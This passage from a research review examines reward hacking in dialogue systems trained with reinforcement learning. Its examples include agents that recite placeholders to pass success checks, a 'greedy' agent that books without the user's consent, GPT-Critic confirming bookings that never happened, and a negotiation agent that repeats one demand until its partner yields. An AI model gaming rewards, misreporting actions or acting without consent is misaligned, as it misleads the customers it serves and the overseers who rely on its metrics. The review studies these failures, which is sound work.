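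When Nekvinda and Dušek scored the human clerks' dialogues, the clerks had given every requested detail in 97% of those that passed the inform test. TCUP's rate is 99.6%, so it almost never leaves out details as people sometimes do. One would expect this pattern from a policy that recites, though it doesn't prove that TCUP does.

The Gaussian version of LAVA has the best BLEU score in the table, but Vlastelica and colleagues think this is because it was under-trained. When they ran its published code for ten epochs (passes through the training data), success averaged only 73.33% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 3.32 points. In their view, the policy had not optimised success hard enough to diverge from human language. They add that TCUP can match that BLEU score by sacrificing some success. A good BLEU score may therefore mean only that training stopped before the policy began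 to exploit the success measure, and training the same system for longer could make the score much worse.

### A language model as part of the reward

HDNO, the system with only 103 distinct words, lost little of its BLEU score while its success rate rose by more than 20 points. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling Hierarchical Structure between Dialogue Policy and Natural Language Generator*, achieved this without freezing the decoder. They used the reward to update both the part that picks the code and the part that writes the words, alternating between them. They argue that updating both at once makes each part adapt to an outdated version of the other.

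They also add a second reward. A language model $D$, trained on the clerks' replies, scores each word by its log probability given the word before:

$$r_t=(1-\alpha)\,r_t^{\text{succ}}+\alpha\,\log D(w_t\mid w_{t-1}).$$

A string of repeated placeholders should score badly on the second term. The policy also receives this reward at every word, not just at the end of the dialogue.

| Version of HDNO | Inform | Success | BLEU |
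|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised checkpoint | 69.5% | 62.0% | 19.10 |
| Both parts updated at once | 83.2% | 73.5% | 19.82 |
| Alternating, success reward only | 96.1% | 84.2% | 18.51 |
| Alternating, with language model ($\alpha=0.0001$) | 96.4% | 84.7% | 18.85 |

Wang and colleagues report BLEU scores that barely support their claim that the language model helps to preserve comprehensibility. With success as the only reward, BLEU was already within 0.6 points of the checkpoint's. Across four values of $\alpha$ spanning a factor of 50, BLEU ranged from 18.50 to 19.04. Changing the search method that picks the final wording has a similar effect on BLEU. With the simplest method, the success-only version scores 18.83 and the version in the last row scores 18.72.

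So something else kept HDNO's language close to the clerks', and the experiments don't isolate it. The checkpoint gave all the requested details in 89% of the dialogues that passed the inform test, and the trained policy did so in 88%. The trained policy's whole gain in success came from offering the right venue or train more often. Perhaps HDNO never learned to recite details, which would help explain why its replies stayed close to the clerks' sentences.

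Wang and colleagues also retrained the word-level system from its published code, and it reached 86.59% success with a BLEU score of 14.08, compared with 1.4 in the original experiment. The collapse is evidently not inevitable, and a different stopping point or some interleaved imitation could explain the difference. But the replies were still bad. When the user gives a day and an arrival time for a train, the system states the price and the train's ID over and over. Wang and colleagues say that it produces as many details as possible to raise its success rate. Its BLEU score is still higher than LAVA's and almost equal to that of TCUP's categorical version.

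### Which gaming a KL penalty stops

TCUP's penalty acts on codes. The training of large language models more often uses a penalty on the words themselves, which grows as the policy's replies move away from those of a reference model, usually the supervised checkpoint. *GARDO* (2025), a work on image generators, gives the known solution for the ideal policy under such a penalty. If $\pi_0$ is the reference and $R$ the reward, the relative probability of two outputs is

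$$\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)}=\frac{\pi_0(x_1)}{\pi_0(x_2)}\,\exp\left(\frac{R(x_1)-R(x_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

When two outputs are equally likely under the reference, the policy gives more probability to the one with the higher reward, even if that output is worse. If their rewards are equal, it gives more probability to the one that is more likely under the reference.

Suppose a customer's question has three possible answers, and that $\beta$ is 0.2. The probabilities are invented.

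| Reply | Probability at the checkpoint | Passes the check? | Weight after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, but omits a detail the check requires | 0.20 | no | 0.20 |
| Fluent recital of every detail | 0.02 | yes | 2.97 |
| Repeated placeholders | $10^{-12}$ | yes | $1.5\times10^{-10}$ |

Passing the check multiplies a reply's weight by $e^{5}$, or about 148. The recital goes from a tenth as likely as the helpful answer to about 15 times as likely. The repeated placeholders get the same boost but remain practically impossible. A KL penalty on the words therefore tends to prevent gaming that makes BLEU drop sharply, but does little to stop fluent gaming, which BLEU mostly misses. Adding the penalty is likely to make BLEU less useful for detecting gaming.

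### More distance, less true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how far a policy should be allowed to move from its starting point, using language models that follow instructions. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of replies, then trained the policy on a smaller model's scores. They could then track the true reward, which nobody can do for MultiWOZ.

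The true reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the curve was

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (unrelated to the weights above). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and $R$ is back at zero, its starting value, at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$. A policy that goes $e$ times as far as the best distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence, has lost everything it gained.

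An explicit KL penalty didn't improve this curve. It raised the proxy score at a given distance but left the true reward there unchanged, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. They also found that different optimisation methods use very different amounts of KL for the same improvement, so KL is a poor measure for comparing methods. In dialogue, the ablation suggests that TCUP's penalty does something that training for fewer epochs would not, since success and BLEU both improved, although BLEU is not the true reward.

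*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) add the amount of preference data, and their formula accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments. More data makes a learned reward more accurate, so a policy can safely move further from its starting point. More data doesn't improve the MultiWOZ success check, because it is a fixed script that makes the same mistakes however many dialogues it scores.

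### Rare, enormous rewards

A policy's reward can change a lot even when its KL divergence is small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a proxy that equals the true reward plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence and almost no gain in true reward.

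A policy can raise its average reward while staying close to the reference model by occasionally writing a reply whose reward is far too high. Suppose the reference model writes, once in a million times, a reply that scores 1,000 points only because of a flaw in the reward. A policy that writes it once in a thousand times gains about one point on average, with a KL divergence of only about 0.006. If the errors are rarer and larger, the same gain requires even less divergence.

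When the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, loosening the penalty keeps increasing the true reward. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. But they doubt that the error is independent of the true reward, and suggest that this dependence is why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall anyway.

The success check never gives a reward above 1, and a bounded reward rules out the catastrophe. However, the assumption that error and usefulness are independent does not hold here, because a reply that lists every detail several times passes the check for the same reason that it is worse for the customer.

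A bounded reward also makes it possible to ask how much drift a higher success rate really requires. Suppose every dialogue has a 57% chance of passing, and training raises it to 79%, roughly as in the latent-action experiment. The smallest KL divergence that can achieve this is

$$0.79\ln\frac{0.79}{0.57}+0.21\ln\frac{0.21}{0.43}\approx0.11$$

for a whole dialogue. A policy would reach that minimum by producing the checkpoint's own passing dialogues more often, in their original proportions, and so in the checkpoint's own language. Real dialogues differ in difficulty, and some may have almost no chance of passing at first, so the true minimum is higher. Still, it seems unlikely that a gain of that size requires anything like the loss of language in the word-level experiment.

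### Penalties that are stricter about unlikely replies

Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}-1\right].$$

In the earlier example of three replies, a policy that writes the repeated placeholders 1% of the time adds about 0.23 to the KL divergence but $10^8$ to the chi-squared divergence. Writing the fluent recital 40% of the time adds 1.2 to KL and 8 to chi-squared. The new penalty therefore penalizes the placeholders far more than KL does, but the recital only moderately more.

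In their experiment with a language model, the reference policy had a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. At their best settings, the KL penalty gave 16.81 and the chi-squared penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the spread between the KL runs. Using a penalty mattered far more than which one was used, although chi-squared was more consistent from run to run.

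Laidlaw and colleagues also propose penalising differences in the situations that a policy reaches, because a penalty on each separate action can miss small changes that add up over a long interaction. For example, a controller that gives a simulated diabetic slightly too little insulin every time can leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The change in penalty would make no difference on MultiWOZ's fixed transcripts, but it could with a live customer.

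Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train against the worst true reward that is compatible with the proxy. If the two rewards have correlation $r$ under the reference policy, and $g$ is the gain in proxy reward in standard deviations, the true reward improves by at least

$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

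standard deviations. Since a gain of $g$ requires a chi-squared divergence of at least $g^2$, the second root measures the drift beyond what the gain needed. Raising success from 57% to 79% is a gain of 0.44. With a correlation of 0.5 and no unnecessary drift, the guaranteed improvement is 0.22. If the divergence is 1, the bound drops to −0.55 and guarantees nothing. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than the earlier chi-squared method in all five of their test environments. Applying the bound to MultiWOZ would require the correlation between passing the check and serving the customer, which nobody has measured.

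Other recent work questions whether distance from a reference is the right thing to control. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalises the size of the training gradient instead. This beat a KL penalty in most of the paper's tests, by the widest margin when the reward model was weak. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some large-scale training now omits the KL penalty. It calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", because a policy that stays close to its reference still maximises the wrong reward, and argues for correcting the reward itself.

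## Rewards learned from the metrics, and the greedy and cautious agents they produce

One way to improve on the success check is to divide the credit for a dialogue among its turns. CASPI (Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement), which Ramachandran and colleagues proposed in 2021, trains a small network to give each turn its own reward. A policy then learns to imitate the clerks' replies, giving more weight to the turns with high rewards.

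### How CASPI learns a reward for each turn

The method has four steps.

1. Split the training conversations in ten different ways into a part for learning and a held-out part. Train ten copies of DAMD, a fairly light dialogue model, by imitation, one on each split.
2. After every pass through the data, have the half-trained copies reply in the held-out conversations. Score each resulting dialogue and store it.
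3. Draw stored dialogues in pairs, and train the reward network to predict how their scores compare.
4. Train the final policy to imitate the human clerks, weighting each turn by its learned reward.

The reward network learns from the half-trained copies' bad replies, because the clerks' conversations contain few of them. The copies make crude errors early in training and subtler ones later.

The score for a whole dialogue is

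$$M=\text{Inform}+\text{Success}+\lambda\times\text{BLEU},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of BLEU. A "hard" version uses the usual all-or-nothing success test, and a "soft" version gives credit for the fraction of requested details that the system provided.

For each turn, the reward network takes in the user's goal, the dialogue state and what the system did, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Let $R(\tau)$ be the sum of these numbers over a dialogue $\tau$. The network's preference for one dialogue over another is

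$$P[\tau_1\succ\tau_2]=\frac{R(\tau_1)}{R(\tau_1)+R(\tau_2)},$$

and training pushes this towards $M(\tau_1)/(M(\tau_1)+M(\tau_2))$. (Ramachandran and colleagues also tried exponentials of the sums, which worked less well.)

Suppose $\lambda$ is 2. One dialogue passes both tests with a BLEU score of 10, so $M$ is 220. Another passes only the inform test but has a BLEU score of 20, so $M$ is 140. The target preference is 220/360, or 0.61, and the network meets it exactly when the two total rewards are in the ratio 220 to 140. If it met the target for every pair, $R$ would be proportional to $M$. The network therefore spreads the metric over the turns without correcting it. If the first dialogue passed because the system recited every address it could, the turns containing those addresses receive part of the reward.

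The second column shows the rewards the network produced for the conversation about the train to Broxbourne. The third column shows, for each turn, the sum of that turn's reward and all later rewards.

| Clerk's turn | Learned reward | This and later rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Asks which day | 0.0614 | 0.4456 |
| Offers a train and a booking | 0.1298 | 0.3842 |
| Books the tickets and gives a reference number | 0.2295 | 0.2544 |
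| Says goodbye | 0.0249 | 0.0249 |

The booking gets about nine times the reward of the goodbye, which answers the complaint that imitation gives too much weight to pleasantries. The booking's weight relative to the question about the day is less clear, because Ramachandran and colleagues give two formulas for the weights. One uses each turn's own reward, so the booking counts almost four times as much as the question. The other uses the discounted sum of present and later rewards, so the question counts most if the discount factor is 1.

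The method's name includes the word "safe" because it guarantees that, with high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the clerks' own behaviour, as measured by the learned reward. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover anything that the metric leaves out.

CASPI has one protection against gibberish. Its final policy learns only from replies that clerks wrote, whereas the policies in the last two sections earned rewards for text they had generated. No clerk wrote [train_id] four times in a row, so this training cannot reinforce that repetition.

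### Results with all the data and with very little

Ramachandran and colleagues applied CASPI to DAMD and to MinTL, a system built on the pretrained language model BART. The table shows end-to-end results for MinTL with and without CASPI, using the hard version of the score.

| Training data | System | Inform | Success | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | MinTL | 84.88% | 74.91% | 17.89 |
| 100% | MinTL with CASPI | 93.79% | 84.88% | 17.47 |
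| 10% | MinTL | 78.08% | 66.87% | 15.46 |
| 10% | MinTL with CASPI | 92.59% | 78.58% | 14.48 |
| 5% | MinTL | 75.48% | 60.96% | 13.98 |
| 5% | MinTL with CASPI | 89.69% | 69.47% | 13.33 |

With the soft score and all the data, the medians over five runs were 85.59% for success and 17.96 for BLEU, slightly above MinTL's BLEU. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them*, reran the published code and report means of 82.80% for success and 17.70 for BLEU, so the improvement is probably real but somewhat smaller.

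Trained on a tenth of the conversations, about 844, the CASPI system beats fully trained MinTL on both inform and success, but its BLEU score is 3.4 points lower. Most of that shortfall comes from having so little text to learn from, though on its own it could suggest gaming. When MinTL is trained on the same tenth, its BLEU score is also low, and the two systems differ by only one point.

### Two bad habits in good English

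CASPI's policies still sometimes behave badly, especially after training on few conversations. Ramachandran and colleagues describe a greedy agent and a cautious agent. The greedy agent books without the necessary details or the user's consent. In their example, it books a taxi without knowing where the user is going or when. The cautious agent gives long-winded replies with more information than the user needs, because leaving out a requested detail would reduce its reward.

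The success check penalizes neither habit, and a policy that learned only from human replies could show both. Clerks book taxis and volunteer postcodes, so a policy can learn these sentences from them and then use them at the wrong moment. Ramachandran and colleagues print one example of each but don't count how often either occurs.

The ACL version (Ramachandran, Hashimoto and Xiong, 2022) keeps both descriptions, but the cautious agent now tries to avoid missing requested information, which the success rate measures, rather than to protect its inform rate. This version also omits a paragraph on future work, which warned that a poorly chosen metric might lead the policy to hack the reward and suggested having people choose between some of the pairs. Its remark about reward hacking in LAVA refers readers to the discussion of CASPI's greedy and cautious agents.

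The tentative sentence about low BLEU and greedy behaviour also comes from that discussion. The link may be partly an accident of the experiments, because greedy agents appeared mostly when training data was scarce, and scarce data lowers BLEU even for a system that isn't greedy.

A greedy policy can make many premature bookings while losing little BLEU, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a policy with a BLEU score of 18 replaces 5% of its replies with premature bookings of the same length, which share no phrases with the reference, and that the original replies had matched about as well as the rest. All four precisions then fall by 5%, and BLEU falls to 17.1. The test set has 7,372 replies, so 5% is about 369, enough to give more than a third of its 1,000 customers a booking they hadn't agreed to. The cautious habit also lowers BLEU only slightly, as DORA's reciting rule showed.

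Feng and colleagues print a conversation in which this happens with GPT-Critic, a system that generates several candidate replies and chooses among them using a learned estimate of reward. A user asks it to book the Hamilton Lodge for six people. At this point the human clerk asked for the day and the number of nights, and CASPI's policy also asks how many nights. GPT-Critic replies that the booking was successful and gives a reference number. It confirms a booking again at each of the next two turns, although in the recorded conversation the clerk's attempt failed and the user asked for another hotel. All of these replies are fluent, and GPT-Critic's BLEU score over the whole test set is 17.83, almost the same as MinTL's. Feng and colleagues chose the conversation to show their own system at an advantage, so it is weak evidence of how often GPT-Critic does this, but it does show that a system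 with an ordinary BLEU score can give greedy replies.

### The price of language in the combined score

CASPI's score includes BLEU, which should discourage a policy from abandoning human language altogether. How well this works depends on how much BLEU counts. The usual formula on MultiWOZ is the combined score, which many papers use to rank systems:

$$\text{Combined}=\frac{\text{Inform}+\text{Success}}{2}+\text{BLEU}.$$

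It is half of CASPI's $M$ when $\lambda$ is 2. One point of BLEU raises it as much as two points of success, or one point each of inform and success. The table applies the formula to the figures that Zhao and colleagues reported in 2019.

| Policy | Average of inform and success | BLEU | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised checkpoint | 66.1 | 18.9 | 85.0 |
| After word-level reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 1.4 | 81.2 |
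| Latent-action checkpoint | 62.7 | 19.1 | 81.8 |
| After latent-action reinforcement learning | 81.0 | 12.8 | 93.8 |

The combined score ranks the word-level policy only 3.9 points below its own checkpoint, because the policy gained 13.6 points on the task side and lost 17.5 points of BLEU. Four more points of both inform and success would have put it above the checkpoint. Its score is also within a point of the latent-action checkpoint's, even though that checkpoint produces normal English.

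The unconstrained policy of Vlastelica and colleagues has a BLEU score of practically zero, but if its inform and success rates were both 96%, its combined score would be 96, higher than any in the table. This is possible because good systems have BLEU scores of only about 20. A policy that sacrifices language quality entirely therefore loses about 20 points, while the task part of its score can rise by 30.

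The imbalance is worse when the combined score serves as the reward for a single dialogue. Passing the success test adds 50 points, and passing both tests instead of neither adds 100, while a drop in BLEU from 20 to 0 subtracts only 20. BLEU would still help somewhat, because between two replies that both pass, the one closer to the clerk's earns more. This reward would therefore discourage the second, third and fourth copies of [train_id], but not the first, even in a reply where the customer needed a question instead.

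Vlastelica and colleagues considered adding BLEU or some other measure of coherence to their reward and decided against it. They point out that reliable metrics are hard to construct. They think scaling is the bigger problem, since someone has to decide how heavily to weight BLEU against task success, and neither metric determines that weight. If the weight is small, the policy can still raise its success rate by producing gibberish. A very large weight would make copying the clerks' wording the best strategy, leaving little point in the second stage of training.

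*Improving Multi-Domain Task-Oriented Dialogue System with Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows how awkward the scale can be. It trains a small version of GPT-2 on

$$\text{Reward}=\alpha\times\text{Success}+(1-\alpha)\times\text{BLEU}+1$$

and describes $\alpha$ as controlling the trade-off between the two. After a manual search, the researchers set $\alpha$ to 3. Read literally, this gives BLEU a weight of −2, so of two replies that both pass, the one less like the clerk's earns more. Perhaps the formula or the value is a misprint. In the main comparison on MultiWOZ 2.1, the success rate rose from 82.0% to 84.6% and BLEU slipped from 17.64 to 16.80. If BLEU's weight really was negative, something else must have held the language in place, and the obvious candidate is the imitation loss, which the system optimises at every step together with the reward.

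### Ranking dialogues instead of scoring them

Feng and colleagues keep CASPI's general approach but compare more than two dialogues at a time. Their first method, RewardNet, converts the combined scores of several dialogues into shares of a total and trains the learned rewards to reproduce those shares. With two dialogues and no further transformation, RewardNet is CASPI.

Their second method, RewardMLE, throws the scores away and keeps only the order. If $J_1,\dots,J_N$ are the total learned rewards of $N$ dialogues, listed from best to worst, it maximises

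$$\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(J_i)}{\sum_{k=i}^{N}\Phi(J_k)},$$

where $\Phi$ is an increasing positive function such as the exponential. The first factor is the probability of picking the best dialogue out of all $N$, the second that of picking the next best from those that remain, and so on. Feng and colleagues suggest that this may be more robust when the scores are inaccurate.

Suppose one dialogue passes both the inform and success tests with a BLEU score of 18, a second passes both with a BLEU score of 5, and a third passes only the inform test but has a BLEU score of 20. Their combined scores are 118, 105 and 70. RewardNet is trained to match their shares of the total, which are 40%, 36% and 24%, while RewardMLE is trained only to match their order. That order still depends on how much weight the combined score gives to BLEU. If the second dialogue is half gibberish and the third is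 a helpful conversation that omits a postcode, both methods still favor the second.

On the full dataset, RewardNet with three dialogues reached 84.28% success and a BLEU score of 17.74, and RewardMLE with five reached 83.38% and 18.97. CASPI reached 82.80% and 17.70 in the rerun. The improvements are small, and neither method lowered BLEU relative to CASPI.

Feng and colleagues then went beyond imitating clerks and also trained the policy directly on the learned reward for its own output, the step where problems began in 2019. They used a less noisy gradient than REINFORCE, gave this part a weight of 0.1, and kept the weighted imitation. BLEU was 18.35 for RewardNet and 18.04 for RewardMLE. Raising the weight to 0.5 improved RewardNet's combined score slightly, from 106.83 to about 107.2. Evidently, training on a learned reward needn't ruin a policy's language if the policy also keeps imitating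 human replies.

### A trained judge as the only reward

The outcome is very different without that imitation. *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues, 2022) used neural networks built to evaluate conversation, each as the whole reward. The metrics were three versions of USR, ATT, MAUDE, and a score from the language model behind the chatbot Blenderbot. Each rates a reply using only the conversation, with no reference reply, which avoids BLEU's main weakness.

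The policy was Blenderbot, and the conversations came from DailyDialog, Empathetic Dialogues and PersonaChat, three datasets of everyday chat with no task to complete. For each of the 18 pairings of judge and dataset, Deriu and colleagues trained the policy ten times and examined the highest-scoring run.

In 13 of the 18 pairings, the policy gave the same or nearly the same reply whatever the other person said. In three it repeated the conversation, and in two it filled a fixed template with words from the conversation. With MAUDE as the judge on DailyDialog, the reply was "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" It scored an average of 0.985 out of 1, compared with 0.898 for human-written replies and 0.664 for Blenderbot before training. In one example, the policy gives this reply to someone who has just mentioned a business meeting.

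| Judge and dataset | Human replies | Strategy the policy found | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUDE, DailyDialog | 0.898 | fixed reply | 0.985 |
| USR retrieval, DailyDialog | 0.928 | parroting | 0.998 |
| USR masked language model, Empathetic Dialogues | 0.384 | fixed reply | 0.912 |
| ATT, PersonaChat | 0.0024 | fixed reply | 0.813 |
| USR full, DailyDialog | 7.904 | template | 7.091 |

The degenerate strategy outscored the human replies in 15 of the 18 pairings. The last row is one of the three exceptions, but even there the judge can be gamed. Copying the conversation scores 9.429, well above the human score, but the policy hadn't found that strategy.

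On ordinary replies from people and chatbots, the full version of USR, one of these learned metrics, had a rank correlation of 0.56 to 0.59 with human ratings, much higher than BLEU's in the tests on Twitter and Ubuntu conversations. That correlation was measured on existing replies and may not hold once a policy is trained on the metric, because training pushes the policy toward replies that the metric scores too highly. Laidlaw and colleagues built this pattern into their definition of reward hacking.

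The fixed replies were grammatical sentences, except with ATT, which rewarded strings of exclamation marks and swear words. A fluency score would therefore have missed most of them, but counting repeats would have caught them. In one run, the share of replies that were identical rose from 0 to 0.94 as the average reward rose from 0.78 to 0.92. Deriu and colleagues built an automatic detector from this share, the variety of the vocabulary and the overlap between each reply and the preceding conversation. They measured the overlap using BLEU, with the conversation in place of the reference, so here a high score revealed the policies that parroted the conversation. The detector identified the strategy in 72% of cases, and the researchers identified the rest by reading the output.

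Selecting the best-scoring of ten runs favours extreme results, and nothing in the training tied the policy to human language, so the experiment shows what a policy learns without constraints. CASPI uses its reward network more safely because it only uses the network to weight replies that clerks actually gave.

### Rewarding the right keyword in the right place

Another design rewards the model word by word against the clerk's reply. *KRLS* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that the success rate depends on a few key tokens, such as the placeholders for phone numbers and addresses, while ordinary imitation treats every word alike. The model is given the clerk's reply up to some point and samples only the next word, and this happens at every position at once.

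A word that matches the clerk's earns a reward of 1. If the clerk used a keyword at that position and the model wrote anything else, the reward is −1. For other mismatches, the reward is the probability that a second model, trained by imitation, gives to the sampled word in that context, so a sensible synonym gets a higher reward than a random word. Keywords also count for more than other words, and the whole reply earns a final reward.

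The agent therefore gains little by reciting placeholders. A phone-number placeholder earns its full reward only where the clerk also gave the phone number. Elsewhere, it earns about as much as any other unlikely word. Booking too early also earns little, because the clerk was asking a question at that point.

Yu and colleagues evaluated the method with the script that Nekvinda and Dušek had released. Success rose from 77.4% to 80.3% and inform from 86.0% to 89.2%, while BLEU went from 18.9 to 19.0. They also tried four other rewards, including one with only the final reward and nothing for individual words. BLEU stayed between 18.8 and 19.0 throughout, so the choice of reward can't explain why it held steady. The procedure probably does, since it always continues from the clerk's own words and alternates with ordinary imitation.

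The gain in success is small compared with CASPI's. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way will struggle to learn replies very different from the recorded ones, which may stop it from doing better than the dataset. This limit makes it hard for the model to learn either greedy behavior or a better strategy than the clerk's.

A test by Yu and colleagues helps to explain where BLEU points come from. Given the true dialogue state, their trained model had a BLEU score of 19.1. When they also gave it the actions the clerk had taken at each turn, such as requesting the day or offering a booking, BLEU rose to 29.8 and success rose from 83.7% to 90.9%. The model's command of English hadn't changed, so the gain of almost 11 BLEU points came from the information about the clerk's decisions. A system that makes its own decisions misses many of those points, whether it asks a sensible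 question that the clerk didn't ask or books a taxi without a destination.

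## Training and testing against simulated users

A sensible question that the clerk didn't ask can also disrupt the conversation, because the user's lines are fixed. In the Indian restaurant example from Cheng and colleagues, the system asks about the area instead of the price range, and the recorded user answers, "Expensive would be great." In another example, the system asks where a taxi should pick the user up, and the user replies with an arrival time. The system then has to continue from a history in which its question went unanswered.

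A user simulator, a program that plays the customer, can answer the question the system actually asked. In the restaurant example, the simulator of Cheng and colleagues replies that the area doesn't matter and asks for a table for six. But no clerk took part in this new conversation, so there is no reference reply for computing BLEU. The policy can also exploit the simulator, which reacts predictably. A policy trained with it will learn whatever gets a good result from it, whether or not that would work on a person.

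### A negotiation partner that gives in

The clearest early case comes from the negotiation game that Lewis and colleagues devised in 2017. Two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each player has private point values for the items that total 10 for the whole set. They exchange messages, and each then enters the split they think they agreed on. Both score zero if the entries differ or if they stop without a deal, which they may do after ten turns.

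The agent trains against a fixed model that has learned only to imitate people. Zhao and colleagues reran this set-up in 2019 with a word-level agent and a latent-action agent. The table shows their results against the simulated partner, with "distinct replies" counting the different messages an agent used across all the test negotiations.

| Agent | Average reward | Deals reached | Distinct replies | Perplexity |
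|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, before reinforcement learning | 3.75 | 59% | 109 | 5.23 |
| Word-level, after | 7.61 | 86% | 5 | 8.23 |
| Latent-action, before | 2.65 | 41% | 58 | 5.35 |
| Latent-action, after | 7.27 | 87% | 202 | 6.14 |

The word-level agent doubled its reward with five messages. Zhao and colleagues found that it had discovered a loophole, in which it kept demanding the hat and the ball until the partner agreed. In one negotiation over four books, a hat and a ball, the partner offers the hat and two books. The agent replies, "I need the hat and ball." The partner refuses and offers the hat and one book, and the agent repeats its sentence. The partner then insists on having the hat. The agent says its sentence a third time, and the partner says "Okay." The agent gets all 10 of its possible points and the partner gets 4, although the hat alone was worth 6 to the partner.

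The agent's English here is correct. The sentence would score well on fluency, and a person reading it on its own would accept it. The agent's perplexity on human messages rose, but the drop from 109 replies to 5 shows the problem much more clearly.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the latent-action agent found real strategies instead of a loophole, since it asks about preferences and varies its offers. The evidence is weaker than the count of 202 distinct replies suggests, because they trained and tested the agent with the same partner. In one of their sample negotiations, the agent asks for the hat and balls, the partner refuses, and the agent repeats the request in different words, which the partner accepts. This deal was fairer, since the partner got 6 points, but counting distinct replies doesn't show whether a reply is a new strategy or an old demand in new words.

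Lewis and colleagues had already tested their own agents on people, who mostly didn't realise they were negotiating with a machine. Some of these agents planned ahead by drafting ten candidate messages, simulating five continuations of each and sending the most promising one.

| Agent | Score against simulated partner | Deals | Score against people | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
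| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score by 1.7 points against the simulated partner but lowered it by 0.4 against people. The loss is small, so I would conclude only that the gain disappeared. When people agreed to a deal, the trained agent scored slightly higher than before (6.4 versus 6.2), but it closed fewer deals. Lewis and colleagues explain that these agents tend to rephrase the same demand every turn, and that people often preferred to walk away with nothing. The simulated partner was trained on human negotiations but didn't reproduce this tendency to walk away well. Perplexity rose by only 0.4, so the problem was hard to detect from that metric.

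### A simulated tourist for MultiWOZ

Cheng and colleagues built their simulator from T5, the language model that MTTOD also uses, and trained it on the tourists' side of MultiWOZ. It receives the conversation so far and a list of open goals, such as getting a postcode. It chooses an action, then writes its sentence. After each exchange, a program removes the goals that the two sides have dealt with. The conversation ends when no goals remain, when it has gone on too long, or when either side says goodbye or thanks the other.

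Three systems trained only by imitation had higher success rates with this simulator than with the recorded users. MTTOD rose from 85.4% to 91.0%, PPTOD from 79.9% to 86.2%, and UBAR from 82.8% to 92.0%, overtaking MTTOD. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the mismatch in the recorded conversations and ask whether MultiWOZ might already be solved.

The inform rates of MTTOD and PPTOD hardly changed, however, so nearly all of their gain came from supplying requested details more often. That may be because the simulator keeps asking until it has every detail on its list. In a recorded dialogue where the clerk volunteered the postcode, the tourist has no reason to ask for it, so a system that waits for the question fails the check. This would support the mismatch explanation, but the simulated tourist could also be easier to serve than a person, and these figures are consistent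 with both explanations.

Cheng and colleagues then trained MTTOD and the simulator together. Each round used 400 conversations and 200 goals from the training set. They updated only the simulator during the first 200 conversations and only the dialogue system during the rest. Every word counted as an action, and the reward was 1 if the conversation met the user's goals and 0 otherwise.

The simulator therefore receives a reward when the system succeeds, so training can make it easier to satisfy. The partner in the negotiation game was fixed, so training could not change it in this way. Cheng and colleagues report results for the trained system only with the simulator that was trained alongside it, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the system.

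In place of BLEU, they used their fluency and coherence scores. Fluency is the average negative log probability per token under the adapted GPT-2,

$$S=-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(y_i\mid y_{<i}),$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of a reply of length $L$, and lower is better. Coherence is the classifier's average confidence, in per cent, that neighbouring turns belong together.

| Dialogues | Success | Fluency (lower is better) | Coherence |
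|---|---|---|---|
| MTTOD with recorded users | 85.4% | 1.09 | 83.7 |
| MTTOD with the simulator | 91.0% | 0.79 | 97.1 |
| Both after reinforcement learning | 97.1% | 0.87 | 93.8 |
| Human test dialogues | – | 1.44 | 93.1 |

Success rose by six points, but fluency and coherence both got worse. Cheng and colleagues warn that using the success rate as the reward can damage the language. In their example, a simulated user wants the postcode and phone number of an expensive restaurant. The trained system gives the restaurant's name and postcode as "Cote is cb21uf," then adds the phone number.

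This is bad English, but much better than the repeated placeholders of 2019. In a similar exchange, the system without reinforcement learning gives a phone number and a postcode in a well-formed sentence and offers more help, but doesn't name a restaurant. A customer might well find the clumsy reply more useful. The success check also requires a named venue, so the reward partly matches the customer's interest here.

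### Two flawed replacements for BLEU

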